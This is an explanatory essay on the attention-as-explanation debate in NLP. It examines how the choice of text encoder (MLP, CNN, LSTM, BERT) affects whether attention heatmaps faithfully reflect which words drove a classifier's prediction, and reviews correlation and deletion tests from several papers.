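# How the text encoder affects the reliability of attention as an explanation

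## Attention heatmaps, encoders and what reliability means

Attention is a component of many neural networks that process language. In a text classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category such as "negative review" or "sports news", the attention layer gives each word position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers often show these weights in an attention heatmap, which prints the text with each word shaded according to its weight. People commonly read the heatmap as an explanation, taking the dark words to be the ones that led the model to its answer. Researchers have disputed that reading since 2019. Part of the dispute concerns the encoder, the part of the network that comes before the attention layer and may or may not combine information from different words.

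Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, print a typical heatmap for a negative film review that includes the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier outputs 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and a reader who sees the heatmap may be tempted to conclude that the word "waste" was largely responsible. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, had earlier shown similar pictures for restaurant reviews, with shading on words like "delicious" and "terrible", and presented attention as a source of insight into which words contribute to a decision. This kind of explanation is called feature attribution, which Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, describe as identifying the features of an input that most strongly affect the model's output for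 that input.

### From words to a prediction

Most of the classifiers in this debate have the same five steps.

1. The model replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers (300 of them in most of Jain and Wallace's models) that is the same wherever the word occurs.
2. An encoder turns the embeddings into hidden states h_1, …, h_T, one vector for each of the T positions in the text.
3. The attention layer computes a score for each hidden state and converts the scores into weights: α_t = softmax(score(h_t)). The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
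4. The model adds up the hidden states in proportion to their weights, c = Σ α_t h_t. The single vector c now stands for the whole text.
5. A final layer, usually a linear one, turns c into a probability for each class.

Two scoring functions are common. The additive one is

score(h_t) = vᵀ tanh(W h_t + b),

where the matrix W and the vectors v and b are numbers that the model learns in training. The scaled dot-product one is

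score(h_t) = h_tᵀ q / √m,

where q is a learned vector and m is the number of entries in a hidden state. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced the additive form for machine translation, in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). There the score also depended on a query, a vector describing what the translation needed next. A classifier with a single input text has no such query. As Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, explain, model builders then either put a learned vector in its place or leave the term out.

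This layer can be called "pooling attention" because it pools many vectors into one. It differs from the self-attention inside a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and today's large language models. In self-attention, every position draws on every other position, in many parallel "heads" and over many layers. Pooling attention produces only one weight per position, so it is easy to show as a heatmap.

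Training adjusts the embeddings, encoder, scoring function and final layer together, usually only to make the classifications more accurate. That objective does not directly reward attention weights for marking important words.

### Encoders, from no context to the whole text

The simplest option is to have no encoder, so that the attention layer weights the raw embeddings. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, include such models as one end of a range. The encoder that Jain and Wallace call "average" is slightly more complex. It passes each embedding separately through one small layer (a linear projection, then a function that sets negative values to zero). The name is a little misleading, because the averaging happens afterwards, in the attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, use nearly the same design, which they call a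 multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and note the equivalence. With any of these word-by-word encoders, h_t depends only on word t.

As a result, "good" receives the same score in every review, even when "not" comes before it. Its weight still varies, but only because the softmax divides by a total that includes the other words. Yang and colleagues wanted a model that could do better, arguing that a word's importance depends heavily on context. "Not good" was one of their examples.

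A convolutional neural network (CNN) adds a little context by computing each hidden state from a short window of words. Jain and Wallace use windows of one, three, five and seven words, so a hidden state can reflect up to three words on either side. Serrano and Smith's windows extend up to two words on either side.

Recurrent encoders process the text in order and carry a state along from word to word. The two standard types are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Yang and colleagues give the GRU's update as

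h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t,

where h̃_t is a candidate state computed from the current word and the previous state, z_t is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each new state is therefore a blend of the old state and new material. The LSTM works on a similar principle, with a separate memory cell. In these studies both types are bidirectional: one pass runs forwards, another runs backwards, and the model joins the two states at each position. Any word in the text can then affect any hidden state. (Yang and colleagues' network is hierarchical, so its word-level encoder covers one sentence at a time, and a second encoder and attention layer combine the sentences.)

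BERT, a transformer trained on large amounts of text before being adapted to a particular task, also combines information from the whole text, and does so again in each layer. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) placed a pooling attention layer on top of BERT to compare it with other encoders on equal terms. Their heatmaps for BERT come from that added layer, not from BERT's own self-attention.

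| Encoder | Words that can affect h_t | Usual label | Studies that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw embeddings) | Word t | No encoder | Serrano and Smith |
| "Average" or MLP | Word t | Non-recurrent | Jain and Wallace; Wiegreffe and Pinter; Chrysostomou and Aletras |
| CNN | Word t and a few neighbours | Non-recurrent | Jain and Wallace; Serrano and Smith; Chrysostomou and Aletras |
| LSTM | The whole text | Recurrent | Jain and Wallace; Wiegreffe and Pinter; Chrysostomou and Aletras |
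| GRU | The whole text, or the whole sentence in hierarchical models | Recurrent | Yang and colleagues; Serrano and Smith; Chrysostomou and Aletras |
| BERT | The whole text, again in each layer | Counted separately | Chrysostomou and Aletras |

In these papers, "non-recurrent" refers to the MLP (or "average") encoder and the CNN, not to BERT, even though BERT has no recurrence either. A more useful distinction here is between word-by-word encoders and contextualised ones, whose hidden states also depend on other words. The CNN has features of both.

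### The weight belongs to a hidden state

An attention layer over an encoder assigns each weight α_t to a hidden state h_t, not to a word. To draw a heatmap, someone displays that weight on word t, a step that is not part of the model. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, describe the procedure as finding the highest weights and then looking up the words at those positions. This is harmless when the encoder processes each word separately. With a bidirectional LSTM, they point out, the weight applies to the word in context, and mixing, the spread of information from one word into the hidden states at other positions, can weaken the weight's connection to the word itself.

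In early work on attention, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio described each hidden state as containing information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the parts around one word. Yang and colleagues described theirs as a summary of the whole sentence centred on one word, then treated α_t as the importance of that word. This is reasonable if the summary is focused tightly enough on the word. Jain and Wallace wrote in 2019 that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally evaluated the assumption that highly weighted words are responsible for the output.

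A heatmap depends on two claims: that α_t indicates how much h_t mattered to the prediction, and that h_t can stand in for word t. It can mislead if either is false. Serrano and Smith deliberately test only the first, which they call the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet. The choice of encoder affects the second most directly.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from people using "reliable" to mean different things. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two of these meanings. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A heatmap that highlights "waste" in a bad review is plausible, since a human reader would have picked the same word, but the model may have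 relied on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made that prediction.

They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not measure it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the heatmaps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting reflects nothing about how the model reached its answers.

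Not everyone keeps to this distinction. Tutek and Šnajder define weights as faithful if they fall mostly on words that a human reader would judge relevant to the task, which is closer to plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether a person wants faithfulness or plausibility. Whether the encoder makes heatmaps less reliable is a question about faithfulness, which the tests below are meant to measure.

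Jacovi and Goldberg observe that using heatmaps as faithful explanations assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. They also think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable for any method, so they recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which tasks. On that view, attention could be faithful enough with one encoder and not with another.

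### How researchers test a heatmap

One approach compares attention with other ways of scoring words. A gradient score measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in one word's input. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute it, so it measures the effect of changing a word while its weight stays as shown in the heatmap. A leave-one-out score is the change in the output when one word is deleted. The two scores are not interchangeable. Bastings and Filippova note that a plain gradient measures sensitivity, and that a model can be sensitive to changes at a position where the actual word contributed little.

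To compare two sets of scores, Jain and Wallace use Kendall's τ, which looks only at rankings. Take every possible pair of words and check whether both scores put the pair in the same order. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs).

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they have no correspondence, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If the two scores agree on the order of 80% of pairs, τ is 0.6.

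Another approach removes items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the predicted class changes, which is called a decision flip. The fewer removals a ranking needs to cause a flip, the better it identifies what the prediction depended on. Serrano and Smith remove a hidden state by setting its weight to zero, rescaling the other weights to add up to 1, and rerunning the final layer. Chrysostomou and Aletras delete the words themselves from the input, which tests the heatmap as people read it, as a measure of each word's importance. They report how often deleting the top word flips the decision and what fraction of the words must be deleted before it flips.

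The third family of tests changes the attention weights but not the text. Jain and Wallace shuffle the weights among the positions 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and record the median change in the output. They also search for weights that differ as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They reason that if the weights explain the prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation and that the model never learned to produce the substituted weights. Their alternatives include training a model with all weights equal, training a second full model to reach similar predictions with different weights, and imposing one model's weights on an MLP to see if they help it classify.

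None of these tests compares a heatmap with a known right answer. Jain and Wallace say they do not regard gradient and leave-one-out scores as "ground truth". In Serrano and Smith's setting, the gold standard would be the smallest set of hidden states whose removal flips the decision, but finding it means trying every subset, and 20 hidden states already have more than a million subsets. Bastings and Filippova point out that deleting words can also mislead, because the shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. The difficulty persists with newer models. Sun (2026) writes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers can still assess faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Attention Meets Post-hoc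 Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study, reports no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate over attention as an explanation.

Comparing encoders partly avoids this problem. If a test is equally noisy for an MLP and an LSTM, a large difference between their results is still informative. But the noise may not be equal, because deleting a word from the input of an MLP leaves every other hidden state unchanged, while in an LSTM it can change all of them.

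## How mixing separates an attention weight from its word

When one word affects many hidden states, its influence on the prediction can depend on the attention weights on all of those states, but a heatmap shows only one of those weights next to the word. A short derivation shows when that one weight is enough.

### The influence of one word

Take a classifier with two classes, and let f be the number that its final layer produces before converting it to a probability. If the final layer is linear, f = w · c + b, where the model learns w and b in training. Because c is a weighted sum of hidden states and the weights add up to 1, Tutek and Šnajder can rewrite this as

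f = Σ_s α_s (w · h_s + b).

Each term in brackets is the score the model would give if all the attention went to position s. The model's actual score is a weighted average of these position scores.

Now change the embedding x_t of word t slightly, and leave the attention weights as they are. The score responds at the rate

∂f/∂x_t = Σ_s α_s (∂h_s/∂x_t)ᵀ w,

where ∂h_s/∂x_t describes how hidden state s responds to word t. With a word-by-word encoder, word t affects no hidden state except its own, so every term with s ≠ t is zero. That leaves

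∂f/∂x_t = α_t g_t, where g_t = (∂h_t/∂x_t)ᵀ w.

The factor g_t depends only on word t. Without an encoder, g_t is w for every word, so the size of the gradient is exactly proportional to the attention weight. With the "average" encoder, g_t differs somewhat between words because the encoder sets different entries to zero for different words.

Even here, a ranking by influence may not match the heatmap exactly. Jain and Wallace's gradient score in effect multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding and takes the absolute value. The only attention weight in the formula is the word's own, but the score also depends on how much evidence the word carries, so a word with a large weight and no evidence scores zero.

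With an LSTM, a GRU or BERT, the influence of word t is a sum over every position that the word has reached, and α_t multiplies only one of the terms. An average review in Jain and Wallace's film dataset has 179 words, which leaves 178 other terms. Bastings and Filippova similarly note that gradient-based methods typically follow the whole path from the input words to the output, whereas attention reflects one point along it, where the hidden states may already contain information from other words.

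A CNN falls in between. If its widest window extends k words to either side, the sum runs only from s = t − k to s = t + k, which is at most five positions in Serrano and Smith's models and seven in Jain and Wallace's. In Jain and Wallace's models, a quarter of the entries in each hidden state come from windows one word wide and so involve no mixing. A CNN heatmap can still shade the wrong word, but the right one should be no more than a few words away.

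### A three-word example

Suppose a classifier reads "The terrible film", and the three words carry evidence of 0, 4 and 0 for the class "negative review". The attention weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Without mixing, the score is 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, all of it from "terrible".

Now suppose the encoder mixes. Each hidden state keeps 0.4 of its own word's evidence and takes 0.3 from each of the other two words. The heatmap is the same as before.

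| | The | terrible | film | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence carried by the word | 0 | 4 | 0 | |
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Position score without mixing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Position score with mixing | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Effective weight of the word with mixing | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | |

The sum in the derivation gives the effective weights. For "terrible", it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.35. The heatmap shows "terrible" with two and a half times the weight of "the", but the model is almost equally sensitive to evidence from each of the three words.

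Without mixing, moving all the attention to "the" lowers the score from 2.0 to 0 and the probability of "negative" from 0.88 to 0.50. With mixing, the same change lowers the score only from 1.4 to 1.2 and the probability from 0.80 to 0.77. The remaining score of 1.2 still comes entirely from "terrible", even though that word's attention weight is now zero.

The same arithmetic shows why two kinds of removal test can give different results. With mixing, setting the weight of the hidden state at "terrible" to zero and rescaling the other two leaves a score of 1.2, while removing the word's own evidence leaves a score of 0. Without mixing, both tests give 0.

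Mixing the words evenly in this way flattens the effective weights but keeps their order, with "terrible" first and "the" last. Changing the order requires uneven mixing. Suppose that information moves one step to the right, so that the states at "terrible" and "film" each keep 0.2 of their own word and take 0.8 from the word before, while the state at "the" keeps all of its own. With the same attention weights, the effective weights become 0.60 for "the", 0.34 for "terrible" and 0.06 for "film". The heatmap still ranks "the" last, although the model is now most sensitive to it. The position scores, in the same order, are 0, 0.8 and 3.2, so most of the evidence from "terrible" is now at "film". Training the attention layer for accuracy would tend to move weight there, and the heatmap would then highlight "film".

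Real encoders do more than average their inputs. The hidden state at "good" may combine information from "not" and "good" into evidence that neither word carries alone, and then there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. The example shows how the attention weight at a position can misrepresent the importance of the word there, but not how often this happens in trained models.

### The weights also depend on the words

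So far the attention weights have stayed fixed while a word changed. In a working model they would move too, because the attention layer computes them from the hidden states. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* works out the full gradient for a single layer of attention directly over embeddings. For one attention head, and without the additional matrices that transformers use, the result is

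∂f/∂x_t = α_t w + α_t (w · x_t − Σ_s α_s w · x_s) q / √m.

The first term is the fixed-weight influence. The second term arises because a change to word t also changes its attention score, and any weight it gains comes from the other words. The difference in brackets is between the word's own evidence and the weighted average for the text.

In the three-word example without mixing, that average is 2.0. A small increase in the attention score of "film" changes the output at a rate of 0.3 × (0 − 2.0) = −0.6, because it draws weight away from "terrible". "Film" therefore affects the prediction even though it carries no evidence, and the fixed-weight derivation does not account for this. With even mixing the rate is only −0.06, because the three position scores are so similar that moving weight between them barely changes the output.

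α_t multiplies both terms, so without mixing a word's own weight still scales its whole influence. The paper offers this as a partial explanation of why gradients correlate with attention in such a simple model, and cautions that it may not hold in deeper ones. With a contextualised encoder, a change to one word can also alter the attention scores at other positions. The additional term then becomes a sum over positions as well, which gives the word more routes to the output that its own weight does not describe.

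*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) derives the gradient of the training loss for attention over embeddings and finds the same two parts. Jain and Wallace's gradient scores measure only the part with fixed attention weights, but their leave-one-out scores include both parts because the model recomputes its attention weights after the word is removed.

### Two hypotheses about recurrent encoders

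Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed with gradients much better for the "average" encoder than for the LSTM, and proposed mixing as an explanation. They hypothesise that the problem arises because attention is computed from hidden states that all the words may influence, but the weights are then presented in relation to the original input. They add in their conclusion that a complex encoder "may entangle inputs in the hidden space", so the poor results should not be terribly surprising.

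Serrano and Smith found that their recurrent models often kept their original prediction after losing a large share of their hidden states. They hypothesise that a recurrent encoder spreads the useful signal from a few informative words across the hidden states of many others. Removing the most heavily weighted states would then leave much of that signal in the remaining ones.

These hypotheses are compatible but different. Jain and Wallace's could be true even if the signal from "terrible" moved entirely to the hidden state at "film". Attention could then identify the important hidden state perfectly, and the only error would be labeling that state "film". Serrano and Smith's requires the signal to spread across hidden states. Their test, which removes hidden states, can detect spreading but not a complete shift from one position to another. Detecting a shift requires intervening on the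 words.

### Attention off by one position in translation

Serrano and Smith cite a precedent for a clean shift. In machine translation, people had often treated attention as a word alignment, a record of which source word each translated word corresponds to. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) checked whether the source word with the most attention for each output word was the one chosen by fast-align, a traditional statistical tool for aligning words.

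Koehn and Knowles found that attention agreed with word alignments for between 72.5% and 78.0% of words in five of the six translation directions they tested, but for 14.9% from German to English. In the German–English sentence they print, every alignment point appears to be off by one position. The system still translated well, and they write that they know of no intuitive explanation. They mention that the encoder is bidirectional and recurrent, so the whole sentence informs each word's representation. They also report seeing divergence as large as this under other data conditions, which makes a one-off accident in training less likely.

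The shifted version of the three-word example would produce this pattern. If the encoder stores the information about a word in the next position, a decoder that attends to that position is attending to the right hidden state. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) also suggests that a model can learn off-by-one attention when recurrent or self-attention connections pass relevant information to neighbouring positions.

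That paper also tries the obvious remedy of removing the encoder, so that the decoder attends directly to word embeddings (with information about word order added). The models are transformers, and their alignments are compared with ones made by people. The alignment error rate improved slightly for German–English, from 0.43 to 0.41, but worsened for Chinese–English, from 0.43 to 0.46.

This is weak support for the mixing hypothesis, though I would not count it as strong evidence against it either.

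Without an encoder, the models also spread their attention more widely, apparently to gather the context that an encoder would have supplied. They translated worse, too. The German–English score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 32.6 to 29.5. Human alignments indicate which words correspond in meaning, but the model may have relied on different words.

### Mixing without a mismatch

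In five of the six translation directions that Koehn and Knowles tested, the encoder was recurrent and attention mostly landed on the expected word. An encoder that can move information between positions may not move it far, or may leave a strong copy at the original position.

How much a GRU mixes words depends on its update gate, z. Along the most direct path, each step keeps a share 1 − z of the old state. If z is 0.1 throughout, about 35% of a word's initial trace remains ten words later, and the word at each position supplies only a tenth of the new state. If z is 0.5, about 0.1% remains. The model learns to set z separately for each word and each entry of the state, so the same architecture can encode each word almost separately or blend a whole sentence together.

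*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) measured how much trained encoders mix information from different words in each hidden state. The researchers used gradients to estimate each input word's share of the influence on a hidden state, then computed the entropy of those shares on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). For bidirectional LSTMs, the average entropy was 0.71 on long film reviews, 0.75 on newsgroup posts and 0.93 on single sentences from film reviews. They conclude that the relationship between words and hidden states is far from one-to-one.

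They also tried sparse attention, which can set many weights to exactly zero, and the LSTM figures barely changed (0.72, 0.68 and 0.91). A heatmap with few shaded words therefore does not imply that only those words mattered. In the three-word example, "terrible" mattered despite its zero weight.

High entropy does not identify which word influences a hidden state most. In a 179-word review, a state could score 0.71 if its own word supplied about 42% of the influence and the other 178 words shared the rest equally. Its own word would then have more than a hundred times the influence of any other, and labelling the state with that word would be fairly reasonable. But a state could also score 0.71 if its own word contributed almost nothing.

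Researchers differ on how much a hidden state typically reflects its own input word. Wiegreffe and Pinter remark in a footnote that the input word usually has a noticeable effect on an LSTM's hidden state at that position. Meister and colleagues cite earlier work in which that contribution was often quite low. Tutek and Šnajder point out that training a model to classify texts does not require it to retain information from the input words, so information about a word stays at its own position only if that helps with the task.

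## Agreement with gradient and word-deletion scores

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores, found that the agreement differed between encoders, and proposed mixing as the explanation. The importance of this difference depends on how well those scores measure a word's influence, which later researchers have questioned.

### Jain and Wallace's experiment

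The experiment covered three kinds of task. The classification datasets contained single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), whole film reviews (IMDB), tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, business and world news, and hospital discharge summaries labelled for diabetes or for the type of anemia. The question-answering datasets contained news articles and three sets of artificial stories called bAbI, in which the answer depends on one, two or three facts. The third task, natural language inference, was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In question answering and natural language inference, the attention layer has a query, which the model computes from the question or from the other sentence.

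For each test text, Jain and Wallace did the following.

1. They ran the model and recorded the attention weights and the output ŷ.
2. They computed a gradient score for each word, holding the attention weights fixed by cutting the attention module out of the gradient calculation.
3. They computed a leave-one-out score for each word, taking half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, this is just the change in the probability of either one.
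4. They calculated Kendall's τ between the attention weights and each set of scores, then averaged τ over the texts.

The table gives the average τ between attention weights and gradient scores for five of the datasets. For datasets with classes, the figures are for class 0 (negative reviews, baseball posts and acute anemia).

| Dataset | Average length in words | LSTM | "Average" encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
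| SST | 19 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

On SST, attention and gradients put about 70% of word pairs in the same order for the LSTM and about 85% for the average encoder. On 20 Newsgroups, they agree on 54% of pairs for the LSTM, barely better than chance.

The two largest gaps warrant some caution. One is on the two-fact bAbI questions, where the LSTM answered only 48% correctly. The other is on 20 Newsgroups, where Wiegreffe and Pinter found that an LSTM classified just as well with all its attention weights equal, so the learned weights may have had little effect on its predictions. The film reviews are probably more reliable evidence, and their gap is a little under 0.3. It is about the same for single sentences as for reviews nine times as long, so longer texts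 do not necessarily widen the gap.

The τ between leave-one-out scores and attention is also higher for the average encoder than for the LSTM, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace also report that agreement is better on datasets where a few words are nearly enough to determine the answer. In the diabetes task, for instance, the word "diabetic" is almost enough by itself, so it tends to receive both a large attention weight and a large gradient.

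The paper gives no correlations for its CNN encoders. The appendix lists their settings, and a companion website has graphs for the various models. Jain and Wallace suggest only that convolutional models "may enjoy similar properties" to the average encoder if designed with care. A CNN should fall between the other two encoders, according to the derivation in the previous section.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the gradient comparison on hospital records averaging about 2,600 to 3,900 words. The tasks included predicting whether a patient would die within a year or return to hospital within 30 days. Average τ was between 0.24 and 0.49 for the LSTM, and between 0.55 and 0.89 for a word-by-word encoder of the same design as before. The gap was widest when the task was to identify which of 25 conditions a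 patient had (0.24 against 0.89), and narrowest for knee surgery patients who returned with complications (0.49 against 0.60).

Even the low correlations in the clinical study were statistically significant, but that is little evidence of their strength. Significance at the usual 5% level requires a τ of only about 0.02 in a text of 3,900 words, compared with about 0.33 in a 19-word sentence.

### How much of the agreement is built in

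For the average encoder, some agreement between attention and gradients is guaranteed by arithmetic. With the weights held fixed, the influence of word t is α_t g_t, where g_t depends only on the word itself. The gradient score is therefore

ŷ(1 − ŷ) · α_t · |x_t · g_t|.

The factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) comes from converting the model's score to a probability. It is the same for every word in a text, so it does not affect the ranking. The rest of the expression is the attention weight multiplied by a measure of the evidence that the word carries, so the test compares the attention weight with a number that contains it.

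If the weights were unrelated to the evidence, and both followed log-normal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale) with the same spread, τ between the weights and the gradient scores would still be 0.5. If the weights were twice as spread out as the evidence on that scale, τ would be 0.70, about what Jain and Wallace measured for the average encoder on SST. An attention layer that had learned nothing about which words matter could therefore produce the same τ.

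With an LSTM, less of the agreement follows automatically from the architecture, because a word's gradient and deletion scores also depend on the attention weights at other positions. Jain and Wallace acknowledge in a footnote that the difference in gradients between the two networks is expected, since the simpler one has a direct path from the output back to each word.

I don't think this makes the comparison worthless.

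The high τ for the average encoder mostly confirms the derivation and is weak evidence that the attention layer has picked out the important words. Still, if the attention weight is a factor in a word's influence, a heatmap of the weights shows something true about the model, however the weights came about. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* opens with an example from sentiment analysis in which attention ranks "popular" first, while every other method in the comparison ranks a different word first.

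Leave-one-out scores seem to avoid the problem, because nobody holds the attention weights fixed. But the weight turns up there too. With a word-by-word encoder, deleting word t leaves the other hidden states and their attention scores alone, and the softmax scales up the remaining weights. Write p_t for the score the model would give if all the attention went to word t, and f₋ₜ for its score after the deletion. The original score is a weighted average of the two,

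f = α_t p_t + (1 − α_t) f₋ₜ,

which rearranges to

f − f₋ₜ = α_t (p_t − f₋ₜ).

In the earlier three-word example without mixing, "terrible", "film" and "the" have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Deleting them one at a time changes the score by 2.0, 0.86 and 0.5. "Film" ranks above "the" only because its weight is larger, since neither word carries any evidence.

Some agreement with leave-one-out scores is also built in, but it comes from the model's structure, not from a choice about how to measure it. Anyone can delete a word from the finished model's input, and with a word-by-word encoder the attention weight helps predict the effect. The 0.375 gap is therefore better evidence than the gap in gradients.

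### Noise from words that hardly matter

Kendall's τ weights every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two methods both give "great" a score of at least 0.8 and every other word 0.06 or less, but they rank those six other words in opposite orders. τ is therefore −0.43, although the two heatmaps would look nearly identical to a reader. Pearson's r, which compares the sizes of the scores, is 0.99.

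Jain and Wallace accept that irrelevant words may lower τ artificially. They reply that such noise should lower τ in every comparison but does not. For the LSTM, gradient and leave-one-out scores generally agree with each other considerably better than either agrees with attention, except on the inference task. Attention over the average encoder also agrees with leave-one-out scores much better than attention over the LSTM does.

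The first comparison is a good reply. The second is weaker than it looks, because the formula above implies that unimportant words are not equally noisy for the two encoders. With the average encoder, deleting a word that carries almost no evidence changes the score roughly in proportion to its attention weight, so attention and deletion rank even the faintest words in the heatmap in the same order. With an LSTM, deleting such a word slightly alters the hidden states around it, and there is no reason for the effect to follow the word's weight. If most words in a review carry almost no evidence, much of the gap in τ could come from words too faint to notice in a heatmap.

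Jain and Wallace suggested comparing only the top few words but noted that it is hard to decide how many to include. In *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, Neely and Schouten (2020) trained LSTMs with sparse attention and used the non-zero weights to determine which words to include. They compared these words using a version of τ designed for partial lists.

With additive attention, τ rose to between 0.72 and 0.91 across the two film review datasets and both kinds of score. Comparing every word instead gave a τ of between 0.21 and 0.34 for the same sparse models. This suggests that attention over an LSTM can pick out the top words fairly well even when its full ranking is poor.

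The result varies with the dataset and the type of attention, though. With scaled dot-product attention, τ for the top words was between 0.44 and 0.65 on IMDB but between 0.01 and 0.26 on SST. Looking only at the top words also raised agreement much less for ordinary softmax attention, where τ stayed between 0.26 and 0.42 for the additive form. Neely and Schouten did not test a word-by-word encoder, so their results don't show whether the gap between encoders shrinks at the top of the ranking.

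### Five more methods and a transformer

Gradients and single deletions are fairly crude ways to score words. Two papers by a group at the University of Amsterdam, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, and Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, replaced them with five newer methods:

- LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.
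- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations with those for a blank input and passes the differences back to the words.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP, a way of dividing credit among inputs that comes from game theory. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT.

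The group applied these methods to an LSTM based on Jain and Wallace's design and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. DistilBERT has no pooling attention, so they used attention rollout, which multiplies the self-attention weights through the layers to estimate how much each word contributes to the final layer. They trained each model three times per dataset and explained 500 test texts each time. Two of the five datasets, SST and IMDB, contain film reviews. The other three contain pairs of texts. MNLI and SNLI are for natural language inference, and the third dataset contains possibly duplicate questions from Quora.

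The table shows averages of the τ values that Neely and colleagues published in 2022. The last two columns leave out the two pairs in which one method builds directly on the other.

| Dataset | Attention with the five methods: LSTM | Attention with the five methods: DistilBERT | Methods with each other: LSTM | Methods with each other: DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
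| SST | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Quora | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Replacing the LSTM with DistilBERT has little effect on how well attention agrees with the other methods, and on Quora the agreement improves. But the other methods agree much less with each other. The 2021 paper, which ran LIME with fewer samples, shows the same pattern. Average τ among the other methods falls from 0.35 to 0.09, while their average τ with attention falls only from 0.18 to 0.16.

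On film reviews, the other methods mostly agree with each other but not with attention over the LSTM. For DistilBERT, the five methods reach no consensus, and attention rollout agrees with them slightly better than they agree with each other.

Noise in τ does not seem to explain this. Neely and colleagues reported similar results with Pearson's r. Jukić and colleagues found higher values with r than with τ for both models, but on DistilBERT most pairs of unrelated methods still had an r of 0.3 or less.

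These experiments cannot isolate the encoder's effect because they do not include a word-by-word encoder, and the switch to DistilBERT changes the kind of attention as well as the encoder.

### What agreement can establish

Wiegreffe and Pinter, who criticised other parts of Jain and Wallace's paper, called the correlation experiments convincing. Neely and colleagues disagree and say that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They argue that it is unreasonable to fault attention for disagreeing with established methods if those methods also disagree with each other. They also point out that similar heatmaps can have uncorrelated rankings. In one of their SST examples, nearly every method highlights the word "technically", yet the average τ is 0.01.

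Their more fundamental objection is that the test assumes one ideal ranking for attention to match. The 2021 paper argues that if such a ranking exists, low agreement means that at most one of the methods can be good. If it doesn't, several methods could disagree and all be faithful, each summarising a different part of what the model does. Jukić and colleagues hold that it does exist, writing that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision.

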